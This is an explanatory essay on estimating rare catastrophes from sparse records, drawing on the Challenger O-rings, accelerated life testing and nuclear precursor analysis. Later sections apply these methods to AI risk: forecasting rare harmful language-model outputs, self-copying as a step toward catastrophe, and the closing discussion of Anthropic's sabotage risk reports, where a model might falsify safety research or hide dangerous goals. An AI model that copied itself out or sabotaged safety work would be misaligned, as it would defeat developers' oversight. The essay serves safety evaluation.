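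Engineers can sometimes measure the size of an effect as well as its direction, because they can cool a ring in a laboratory without launching a shuttle. Thiokol did this ten months before the accident. In the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, Boisjoly recalls that the seals lost contact with the surface for several seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. These results left no doubt that cold slowed the seals, but they were a poor guide to the probability of failure. The gap in a real joint opens fully within about 0.6 seconds, so by this measure the rings should have been too slow even at 75°F. Yet only one of the nine flights at 72°F or warmer had any damage. The laboratory test left out the gas pressure that normally pushes the ring into place in flight.

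After the accident, the commission's investigators tested O-rings in small rigs that reproduced both the pressure and the widening gap. At 25°F, the rings usually sealed if the gap started at 0.020 inches. They usually did not if it started at 0.004 inches, which squeezed the ring tightly, and at that gap they did not seal consistently below 55°F. The gap in the joint that failed averaged about 0.004 inches. The danger from cold therefore depended heavily on the initial gap, which none of the six statistical models included. The commission cautioned that even these rigs did not faithfully reproduce a full-sized joint.

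Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the extrapolation enormous and recommend a Bayesian model whose theoretical structure remains correct at every temperature. That is an advantage over a curve chosen for convenience, but the model still needs information about cold rings. King and Zeng's position seems more useful here. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, they prefer checks based on data whenever researchers are unsure of the form of the curve or whether it applies to the new case. Researchers can rely more on theory where the mechanism is well understood.

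AI developers can also test one step of a failure directly, as engineers did with the O-ring rigs. For example, some catastrophes would require a model to copy itself to another computer, and developers can test whether a new model can do this in a contained setting instead of extrapolating from its predecessors. The test will mislead them if it omits something that matters in use, as Thiokol's omitted the gas. Knowing which way capability affects the hazard helps developers less than knowing the effect of cold helped the shuttle engineers. Two of six rings had eroded at 53°F, so if cold never reduces the risk, the estimated chance of erosion at 31°F should be at least one third. Assuming that capability never reduces the hazard tells developers only that the hazard is at least zero, because no catastrophes are on record.

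## Refrigerator compressors: accelerated life tests and their limits

The shuttle engineers had to judge conditions harsher than any in their record. Manufacturers try to avoid this by testing products under harsher conditions than the products will face in use. In the 1980s General Electric (GE) did this with a new refrigerator compressor. None of the compressors failed in the tests, but they began to fail in customers' kitchens, and GE replaced every one it could find.

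*Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) lists the case among reliability disasters. GE was losing market share in the early 1980s, and between 1983 and 1986 it designed, tested and began to make a cheaper "rotary" compressor. It stopped accelerated testing after one year without a failure. By 1987 more than a million of the compressors were in service. The first failure came after a year and a half, and virtually all of the compressors would have failed early. The total cost was more than $450 million.

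*Cold Competition* (Magaziner and Patinkin, 1989) describes a compressor that GE could make more cheaply than its Japanese rivals could make theirs, but only by mass-producing it to a tolerance that no manufacturer had ever achieved. An owner on an appliance forum, in *Bad GE fridge compressor design from the 80s question*, recalls that GE mailed a notice and replaced the compressor in a 1988 refrigerator after one year with a different type, because so many were failing. The cause is less certain. Wear is plausible because it would fit Meeker's timeline, in which no compressors failed at first but nearly all were going to fail later.

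Many compressors can fail later even if none fails in the test, provided the hazard rises steeply with age. Suppose a manufacturer tests 500 compressors under conditions that reproduce five years of wear, and none fails. The 95 percent upper bound on the share that fail within five years is 0.6 percent. With a constant hazard, at most about 1.2 percent would fail within ten years. But in a Weibull model with a shape parameter of 8, doubling the age multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2⁸, or 256, so as many as 78 percent could fail within ten years.

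A shape parameter of 8 is high but not absurd. Meeker also analyses a type of missile whose rocket motors failed catastrophically in three of about 2,000 firings, all in older missiles. The best-fitting shape parameter was 8.1, although an estimate based on three failures is very uncertain.

GE's test may also have reproduced much less wear than a year of harsh running would suggest, depending on how test time converts to ordinary use.

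### Converting test time into ordinary use

In an accelerated life test, engineers run products under harsher conditions, such as higher temperature, humidity or voltage, chosen to speed up the physical and chemical processes behind certain failures (Quality Progress, 2020). Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a satellite whose makers have eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years. Each month of testing has to represent between 15 and 23 months in orbit.

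The simplest way to speed up a life test is to use the product more often. A certain washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, that falls to about ten months, assuming the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace. That assumption can be wrong in either direction. A toaster that never cools down between slices may wear out after fewer slices than it would in normal use. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test overstates their life.

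Heat is another common method. In the late 1800s the chemist Svante Arrhenius found a formula for how temperature affects the speed of a simple chemical reaction:

R = γ₀·e^(−Ea/kT)

R is the reaction rate, γ₀ is a constant for the material, and T is the temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. Boltzmann's constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, the minimum energy the reaction needs. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in ordinary use cancels γ₀ and gives the acceleration factor:

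AF = e^[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

If a single reaction causes the failures, an hour of testing is equivalent to AF hours of use. Most failures involve several steps, so Escobar and Meeker prefer the term "quasi-activation energy". In their view, applying one Arrhenius formula to the whole process requires a strong assumption that usually cannot be verified completely.

Suppose a batch of chips runs at 125°C for a total of one million device-hours without a failure, and customers will use the chips at 55°C. If the failure rate is constant, its 95 percent upper bound at 125°C is about 3 failures per million device-hours, or 3,000 per billion. The bound at 55°C is that figure divided by the acceleration factor.

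| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Acceleration factor | Upper bound at 55°C (failures per billion hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 464 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 134 |
| 0.7 | 78 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 11 |

The last bound is about one fortieth of the first, although the test is the same. Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability specialist R. A. Evans, who thought acceleration factors of 10 were reasonable but much larger ones tended to be imaginary, the product of "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". A factor of 10 between these two temperatures corresponds to an activation energy of 0.37 electronvolts and an upper bound of 300 failures per billion hours.

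### Finding the activation energy

The test had no failures, so it cannot help choose a row of the table, just as a record with no events cannot supply the slope in a covariate model. A second batch with no failures at 85°C would not help either. The activation energy has to come from physics or from tests in which something failed.

Escobar and Meeker include a test of the second kind, on an electronic device meant for use at 10°C:

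| Temperature | Devices tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 30 | 0 |
| 40°C | 100 | 10 |
| 60°C | 20 | 9 |
| 80°C | 15 | 14 |

As a rough estimate, if each device has a constant failure rate and all the tests lasted equally long, the cumulative hazard is 0.105 at 40°C, 0.598 at 60°C and 2.71 at 80°C. The rise from 40°C to 60°C implies an activation energy of 0.78 electronvolts, and the rise from 60°C to 80°C implies 0.77. Extending that trend down to 10°C gives a failure probability of about 0.5 percent over the same length of test. With no failures among 30 devices, the test at 10°C could only put an upper limit of about 10 percent on that probability.

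The hot tests add a lot of information because devices failed in them. The absence of failures among the 30 devices at 10°C does little to confirm the extrapolation. That result would have about an 86 percent chance if the estimate were right, and a 74 percent chance if the true risk were twice as high. Escobar and Meeker warn that the data can typically reveal only the most serious errors in the model, and that they are usually least informative near the conditions of ordinary use.

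Engineers can sometimes estimate the effect of stress before anything fails by measuring deterioration. In one test of light-emitting diodes, a diode counted as failed once its light output had dropped to 60 percent of its initial value. None reached that point during the test. The analysts extrapolated each diode's decline to 60 percent and used the projected failure times to estimate how temperature and current affected the diodes' lives.

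If GE's compressors failed through wear, a similar approach might have helped. Technicians could have measured the moving parts of the compressors that survived the test, since a count of failures doesn't distinguish a compressor about to seize from one in perfect condition.

### Failure modes that a stress test misses

The acceleration factor applies to one way of failing. Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that extrapolating from these tests raises serious concerns, often because a product can fail in different ways at different levels of stress.

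Some failures occur only under extreme stress. In the diode test, a new type of failure appeared at 130°C and the higher of two currents. When engineers included those results, the model produced physically impossible estimates of the diodes' lives in ordinary use, so the analysts left the results out. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that spent heavily to eliminate a failure that customers would never have seen, because the stress of the test had caused it.

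The opposite mistake is more dangerous. One type of failure can dominate the test while another dominates in use, because heat speeds up the first much more than the second. Suppose a chip can fail through either of two independent mechanisms:

| | Activation energy | Failures per billion hours at 125°C | Failures per billion hours at 55°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 0.9 | 10,000 | 37 |
| Mechanism B | 0.3 | 1,000 | 155 |
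| Total | | 11,000 | 192 |

Mechanism B causes one in eleven failures in the test but four in five in customer use. An engineer who noticed only mechanism A and applied its acceleration factor to all 11,000 failures would predict 41 failures per billion hours of use, when the true figure is nearly five times as high.

A test with no failures leaves no broken parts to show which failure mechanisms exist, so a cautious engineer would use the lowest activation energy of any plausible mechanism. If a mechanism does not depend on heat, its acceleration factor is 1, and the bound stays at 3,000. If cold makes a mechanism worse, the hot test gives no bound on it. For example, an engineer who had tested the shuttle's O-rings only in an oven would have seen them at their most responsive.

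A product may fail at a stress between two tested levels yet survive a higher one. Porter, in *Wrong Method*, describes valves that failed at one temperature but worked well at any higher or lower one. A test at one or two fixed temperatures would have missed the fault, and customers would have discovered it. Porter recommends varying all the sources of stress randomly and simultaneously, because the most common warranty problem is a failure that nobody anticipated. This method is good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often they will occur, because nobody has a formula for converting results under a random mixture of stresses into failure rates in ordinary use.

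AT&T, the American telephone company, also relied on an accelerated test that turned out badly. Meeker's list includes a lead-acid battery that the company introduced in 1972. The test had predicted a life of 70 years, and AT&T installed hundreds of thousands of the batteries during the decade. Problems began in 1978, and a large proportion had to be replaced. Records from ordinary use could not have contradicted the 70-year prediction in advance, because the design was new and nobody had owned such a battery for more than a few years.

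### From harsh tests to mild use, and the reverse

If heat never makes a chip more reliable, a test with no failures at 125°C still bounds the failure rate at 55°C, even when the activation energy is unknown. The upper bound of 3,000 failures per billion hours applies at both temperatures. The Arrhenius factor only lowers the bound at 55°C, so an engineer who distrusts the factor can leave it out.

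If the million hours without a failure were at 55°C and the chips will run in an engine compartment at 125°C, the bound of 3,000 failures per billion hours must be multiplied by the acceleration factor instead of divided by it. The bound becomes about 67,000 at an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, 233,000 at 0.7 and 807,000 at 0.9. Without a limit on the activation energy, there is again no upper bound on the failure rate.

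If capability makes a catastrophe more likely, the record of weak AI systems resembles the record at 55°C, because both come from milder conditions than the ones we want to know about. To copy the engineers, a developer would have to test a model more capable than the one it planned to release. But a sufficiently capable model might cause the catastrophe during the test, whereas a compressor that fails in a laboratory destroys only itself.

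Developers can still apply other kinds of stress to an existing model. They can remove its safeguards, or ask it the same dangerous question thousands of times. As in the engineers' tests, they then use results from harsh conditions to estimate how it will behave in ordinary use. These tests can also miss failures in the same way, for example if they remove the model's safeguards but don't give it the tools that customers will.

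### Forecasting rare answers from small tests

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting failures at that larger scale. A red-team benchmark with one answer per query records only whether each answer was harmful, so a clean result gives only a rule-of-three bound. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand. This probability can be measured before the failure appears in an ordinary test, just as a diode's dimming can be measured before the diode fails.

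Most of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. To predict how high these will be, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If one query in n has a score of at least ψ, then

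ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The analyst estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7 percent. Somebody who sent the worst of the 100,000 queries to the model 60 times would probably get a harmful answer, although sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have produced none.

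Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries at a time, drew test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 from them, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save time, in most experiments they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, not of a complete and usable answer.

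The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest.

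This is useful accuracy for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A line fitted to ten points also shifts a good deal when one point changes.

The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption can matter a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a query, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

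Angell and colleagues also measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when a model answers each request only once. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The ranking of two models also changed with repeated answers, since Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each had answered every request about 1,000 times.

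Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues found a shortcut that closely resembles an accelerated life test. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from this unsafe version, and convert the result back to the original model. The technique is called importance sampling. If the original model gives answer x with probability p(x) and the unsafe version with probability q(x), the estimate is the average over the sampled answers of

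h(x)·p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. The estimated risk for the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful ones 95 percent of the time, while 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 250. On their benchmarks, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

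The ratio p(x)/q(x) corresponds to the Arrhenius factor, but having both versions of the model lets the developer calculate it exactly for every answer. This removes the main weakness of the engineers' method. The developer can still miss the equivalent of a hidden failure mechanism, because a harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives will probably be missing from the sample. The estimate also depends on which answers another model classifies as harmful.

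Angell and colleagues then use extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues did, to predict the average and worst risk on queries they have not tested. Both extrapolate to more queries on the same model. The theory supports a straight line there because every query comes from one distribution and goes to one fixed model. No comparable theorem covers a change of model, so if a measure of capability replaced the number of queries, the only support for the line would be its fit to past models.

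Importance sampling can't bridge that gap either, because it requires the stronger model's own probabilities, so that model has to exist already. Even then, answers from a weaker model would be a poor sample. Suppose the stronger model writes a workable plan for an attack once in 100 attempts, and the weaker one does so once in a trillion. A million answers from the weaker model would almost certainly contain no such plan, so the estimated risk for the stronger model would be zero when the true figure is 1 percent.

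## Nuclear reactors: estimating meltdowns from precursors

Engineers can run a compressor or a chip under harsh conditions until it fails, but they cannot do that with a whole nuclear reactor. American regulators instead use precursors, the lesser failures at working plants, to estimate how often reactor cores will be badly damaged. They assign each precursor a conditional catastrophe probability, the chance that it would have led to such damage.

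The accident here is overheating of the core, which contains the fuel. Radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel after a reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep the fuel under water. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel is damaged and may melt.

### The record before 1979

*Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) counts 432 reactor-years of American commercial operation from 1969 to the end of 1979. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The first accident with severe core damage came in March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after roughly 400 reactor-years without one. For the period before the accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/400, or 7.5 core melts per 1,000 reactor-years.

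The official estimate, from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), was about 0.05 core melts per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 20,000 reactor-years. The bound from the record was 150 times as high. Lowering it to the study's figure would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. The United States has 95 commercial reactors today, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, and they would need more than 600 years to accumulate that many.

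The clean record was consistent with WASH-1400 but gave the study hardly any support. The chance of seeing no core melt in 400 reactor-years was 98 percent at the study's rate, and still 82 percent at ten times that rate.

WASH-1400's analysts calculated its low figure by breaking possible accidents into steps, estimating the chance of each step and multiplying. Some of those estimates came from other industries because reactors had produced so little data. In *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982), the transcript of a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meeting, the official R. M. Bernero recalls that the rates for broken pipes came from comparisons with oil refineries. He adds that small leaks of cooling water later proved about ten times as common as the analysts had assumed.

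### Treating a calculation as an expert's opinion

*Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (Apostolakis and Mosleh, 1979) combines the operating record with the calculated core-melt rate. It first derives a probability distribution for the rate from operating experience, including near misses. It then updates that distribution by Bayes' theorem, treating the WASH-1400 figure as an expert's opinion. It weights the opinion using a model of the expert's credibility, which includes the views of WASH-1400's critics.

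The statistician Martz, in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method* (1979), called this a misapplication because analysts normally use opinion for the prior and data for the update. Another statistician, Easterling, agreed in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1980) that the paper had reversed the two roles. Apostolakis and Mosleh answered Martz in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"* (1979) that new evidence about events as rare as core melts will almost always be expert opinion.

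Bayes' theorem gives the same answer whichever of the two steps comes first, provided the inputs are the same. The more serious problem is that, to use an opinion as evidence, an analyst has to judge how likely the expert would have been to give that figure at each possible true rate, and there is no record from which to measure this. Apostolakis and Mosleh accepted that both the prior and the likelihood are subjective.

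Suppose an analyst thought the WASH-1400 rate and a rate of 1 per 1,000 reactor-years equally likely. The 400 clean reactor-years would raise the probability of the lower rate only to 59 percent, so the conclusion would still depend mostly on how much the analyst already trusted the study. A record of one accident in 432 reactor-years would instead give the higher rate a probability of 93 percent. On almost any reading, Three Mile Island was stronger evidence than all the clean years before it, although Apostolakis and Mosleh thought it wrong to treat the accident as just another data point.

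### The precursor method

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, after a committee that had reviewed WASH-1400 recommended analysing precursors as they occurred. Its analysts read the reports that plant operators file when something goes wrong. If an event disturbed the plant, such as the loss of its outside power supply, the analysts estimate how likely the remaining safety systems were to fail. If a safety system was broken but nothing needed it at the time, they also have to estimate the chance of a disturbance while it was broken.

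Analysts use an event tree to calculate the conditional probability that a precursor leads to core damage. The tree starts from the precursor and splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage gives the conditional probability.

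For example, suppose a plant loses its outside power. Its emergency generators fail one time in 50, a steam-driven pump that could cool the core without them fails one time in four, and operators fail to restore power in time on one occasion in five. The conditional probability of a meltdown is then 1/50 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 0.001.

At another plant, a monthly test finds an emergency pump broken. The analysts assume it had been broken for half the interval between tests, which is 1/24 of a year. If disturbances that require the pump occur 1.2 times a year, the expected number of disturbances in that time is 0.05. If the other pumps would not be enough one time in five, the conditional probability is 0.01.

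The estimated rate of core damage is the sum of the conditional probabilities p divided by the exposure T:

rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years produce the following precursors and no core damage.

| Precursor | Number | Conditional probability of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Emergency pump found broken | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
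| Fire that disables several systems | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 26 | | 0.17 |

The estimate is 0.17 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, whereas the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 3. More than half of the estimate comes from the fire, so it is less precise than a list of 26 events suggests. It would be 0.07 without the fire and 0.27 with a second one.

### The first results and the industry's objections

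*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) applied the method to the years 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 event reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. They classed 52 of these as significant, with conditional probabilities of about 0.001 or more. They assigned Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because it had ended in severe core damage. They assigned 0.39 to a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and 0.25 to a 1978 loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California.

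They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The top of that range is the sum of the 52 conditional probabilities, about 1.94, divided by 432 reactor-years. The bottom is 34 times the WASH-1400 figure, although the comparison is loose because severe damage does not always mean a melt. In August 1982 Purple, in *Board Notification*, told reactor licensing boards that the estimate was much higher than those of past studies and was not an official NRC position.

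The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reassessed most of the 52 events and estimated a lower conditional probability in almost every case. Basin and colleagues compare the two sets of figures. They worked for Science Applications, which had employed Minarick and Kukielka, so their review was less independent than its title suggests. They still report INPO's objections in detail.

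The largest disagreement in absolute terms was over Browns Ferry. The fire damaged the controls of the high-pressure cooling systems. Operators opened relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure so that weaker pumps could push water in. That evening they lost control of the valves for nearly four hours. The water stayed at least 1.2 metres above the fuel.

| Chance of failure after the fire | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
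|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Conditional probability of core damage | 0.39 | below 0.0036 |

In this event tree, the core is in danger if high-pressure cooling fails and operators then either cannot lower the pressure or cannot get the weaker pumps to work. With INPO's figures, the chance of this is 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035. With the study's figures, it is 1 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or 0.325. A possible later failure of long-term cooling accounts for the rest of the study's 0.39.

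Both groups studied the same fire but differed over how much credit to give improvised repairs, such as restoring one cooling system with a short length of pipe stored nearby. Three such modest-looking judgements changed the result by a factor of about 100.

These differences would have mattered even more without Three Mile Island. The study's figures for the other 51 significant precursors add up to about 0.94, which gives 2.2 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. INPO's figures for those it reassessed add up to no more than about 0.03, which gives 0.07 per 1,000, close to WASH-1400. Before the accident, the count of meltdowns was zero, so it would not have helped an analyst choose between the two estimates.

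INPO also objected to adding an actual accident to the probabilities of accidents that had not happened. This criticism is correct, and a short calculation shows the size of the error. If a precursor has a conditional probability p, it becomes an accident with probability p and counts as 1. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, it counts as p. Its average contribution is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p²

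For small p this is almost twice the correct value. An analyst can count accidents or add up conditional probabilities, but mixing the two inflates the estimate. To avoid this, Basin and colleagues suggest treating only the first part of the Three Mile Island accident as the precursor and assigning probabilities to the failures that followed.

Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the 1982 estimate. In the study's preface, W. B. Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the project, warned that the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred.

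### The record since 1979

No American power reactor has suffered severe core damage since Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the rates estimated in 1982, 7 to 18 such accidents would have been expected. Even at the lower rate, the chance of none would have been about one in 900.

The estimate may have been too high, but the plants also changed. Purple told the licensing boards that modifications the NRC had already required should remove about 85 percent of the risk estimated in the study. If they did, the expected number of accidents since then falls to between 1 and 2.7, and the chance of seeing none rises to between 7 and 36 percent. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's follow-up study covering 1980 and 1981, found signs that the rate had already fallen, though not every decrease was statistically significant. The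 later record therefore rules out the 1982 rates for later reactors, but we can't tell from it whether those rates were right for the 1970s.

Outside the United States, one reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011 suffered core damage. If Fukushima is counted as one accident and Three Mile Island is included, there have been three accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 0.15 per 1,000 reactor-years. This rate is three times the WASH-1400 figure and well below the 1982 range, though it combines very different reactor designs.

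The programme continues, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June. In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) counts 10 precursors for 2024 among 165 event reports and one inspection finding. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten years since the programme began. The threshold for counting a degraded safety system as a precursor is now one in a million, so many of these events were far from an accident. For instance, when a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power in July 2024, the conditional probability of core damage was 4 in a million.

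Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. Hunter finds no statistically significant trend in the total risk and no increase in any group of precursors, and concludes that the NRC's oversight remains effective. But because two events account for so much of the risk, the total could change substantially by chance. Failures of emergency diesel generators have also become more frequent, with 16 precursors in three years, equal to the programme's record.

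### What the estimate depends on

The sum includes only precursors that somebody reports and an analyst recognises. Minarick told the NRC meeting in 1982 that his team had screened a tenth of the reports a second time and concluded that the team had found about 83 percent of the precursors. If the missed ones were similar to the rest, dividing by 0.83 corrects the total for them. But this does not account for events that operators did not have to report. They had to report a loss of the main water supply to the steam system, a common start to an accident sequence, only if something else also went wrong.

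Precursors must also share a path with the accident. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors at once. An estimate based on broken pumps and brief power cuts at plants that had never flooded would have left out that path. By the rule of three, a kind of precursor that did not appear in the worked example's 1,000 reactor-years could still occur up to 3 times per 1,000 reactor-years. If half of those events led to core damage, they would add as many as 1.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, almost nine times the example's total estimate. The precursor method therefore replaces one zero-event bound with a sum that omits every path not yet seen, and each omitted path has its own zero-event bound.

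When several precursors lie on the same path to core damage, the sum can count one risk more than once. Suppose core damage requires a loss of outside power, which happens once in ten years, while backup systems A and B are both broken. A is broken 2 percent of the time and B 5 percent, independently. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000 a year. An analyst could get that figure from the power losses alone by giving each a conditional probability of 0.02 × 0.05. If the analyst also counts the periods when A is broken and the periods when B is broken, each set adds another 1 in 10,000, and the total is three times the true rate. Minarick and Kukielka made a rough allowance for multiple counting, which is one reason they gave a range.

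The conditional probabilities must also be stable. After a serious precursor, engineers usually repair the fault and often change the design or training at other plants, so the original probability soon stops applying. Basin and colleagues conclude that the 1982 estimate describes past performance and does not predict the future. They add that a minor precursor at one plant could be a major one at another with different equipment, and recommend that each plant do its own assessment of the events, among the 529, that apply to it.

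### Heinrich's triangle

An older and simpler method assumes a fixed ratio between lesser events and serious ones. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every workplace accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many inferred that reducing the number of accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

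Critics object that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Suppose a refinery has 300 slips a year, each with a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing someone, and 30 gas leaks, each with a 1 in 30 chance. Each year, slips cause 0.1 expected deaths and leaks cause 1. A campaign that halves the slips reduces incidents by 45 percent but expected deaths by less than 5 percent. The managers would see a much better safety record even though the danger from leaks, which is most of the total, was unchanged.

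A fixed ratio fails for reactors in the same way. From 1969 to 1979, reactors had one severe accident and 169 precursors. Applying that ratio to the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 gives 0.44 expected accidents, or about a 36 percent chance of at least one. But the recent list includes events with only a few-in-a-million chance of leading to a severe accident, which earlier analysts would not have counted as significant. The NRC avoids this error by giving each precursor its own probability, as the 1989 shuttle analysis did in estimating how often an eroded O-ring would lead to disaster.

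### Why reactors suit the method

Reactors are unusually well suited to this kind of estimate. A plant runs for decades with much the same pumps, valves and generators, and operators test its safety systems regularly, so analysts can measure how often each part fails even though the core has never melted. In the first study, for example, emergency feedwater pumps had failed because of clogged strainers, overtightened packing and missing fuses. Most paths from such a fault to core damage follow from known physics and the plant's layout, so engineers can map them in advance.

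Operators and regulators also had time to learn, because the same designs stayed in service long enough for precursors to accumulate, for critics to dispute the probabilities, and for later analysts to replace generic event trees with models of individual plants. If a system changes greatly every few months, its conditional probabilities may be out of date before there are enough precursors to estimate them, a difficulty that also applies to the AI incidents of 2026. And if nobody can list the steps between a lesser failure and the catastrophe, analysts can't build an event tree. They can still choose a conditional probability by judgement, but experts on the Browns Ferry fire disagreed by a factor of a hundred even though they had the plant's design, a detailed timeline of the fire and nearly identical event trees.

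## Anthropic's risk reports: evidence from earlier models

AI developers replace their leading models far more often than utilities replace reactors, so when they release a model, most of the experience they can cite comes from earlier models. Anthropic has argued in writing from this kind of experience since October 2025, and has revised the argument as its models became more capable.

The argument concerns what Anthropic at first called sabotage. A model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research could falsify results, which could lead the company to trust a faulty safeguard. The event in question is therefore a contribution to a catastrophe, and that contribution could go unnoticed for a long time.

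*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. The most capable of these were Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

### The continuity argument

Anthropic set out its reasoning about earlier models in February 2026, after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* deals with that model alone, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all its models and several kinds of catastrophe. The argument is almost word for word the same in both:

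1. Many people used the earlier models, including Opus 4.5, and some used them where a great deal was at stake.
2. If any of those models had consistently pursued dangerous goals, there would probably have been warning signs.
3. Nobody has reported such signs, so Anthropic's training process tends to produce models without dangerous goals.
4. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capability, so it is very unlikely to have such goals either.

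Anthropic describes this as evidence from continuity. It applies mainly to coherent goals, which a model would pursue across many situations while trying to keep them secret. Anthropic admits its case is weaker for dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

Anthropic also warns that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires experience with an earlier model that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable than the new one. People must also have looked for early warnings in that experience and found no significant ones. Even if the two models are very similar, somebody could have poisoned the training data of the newer one.

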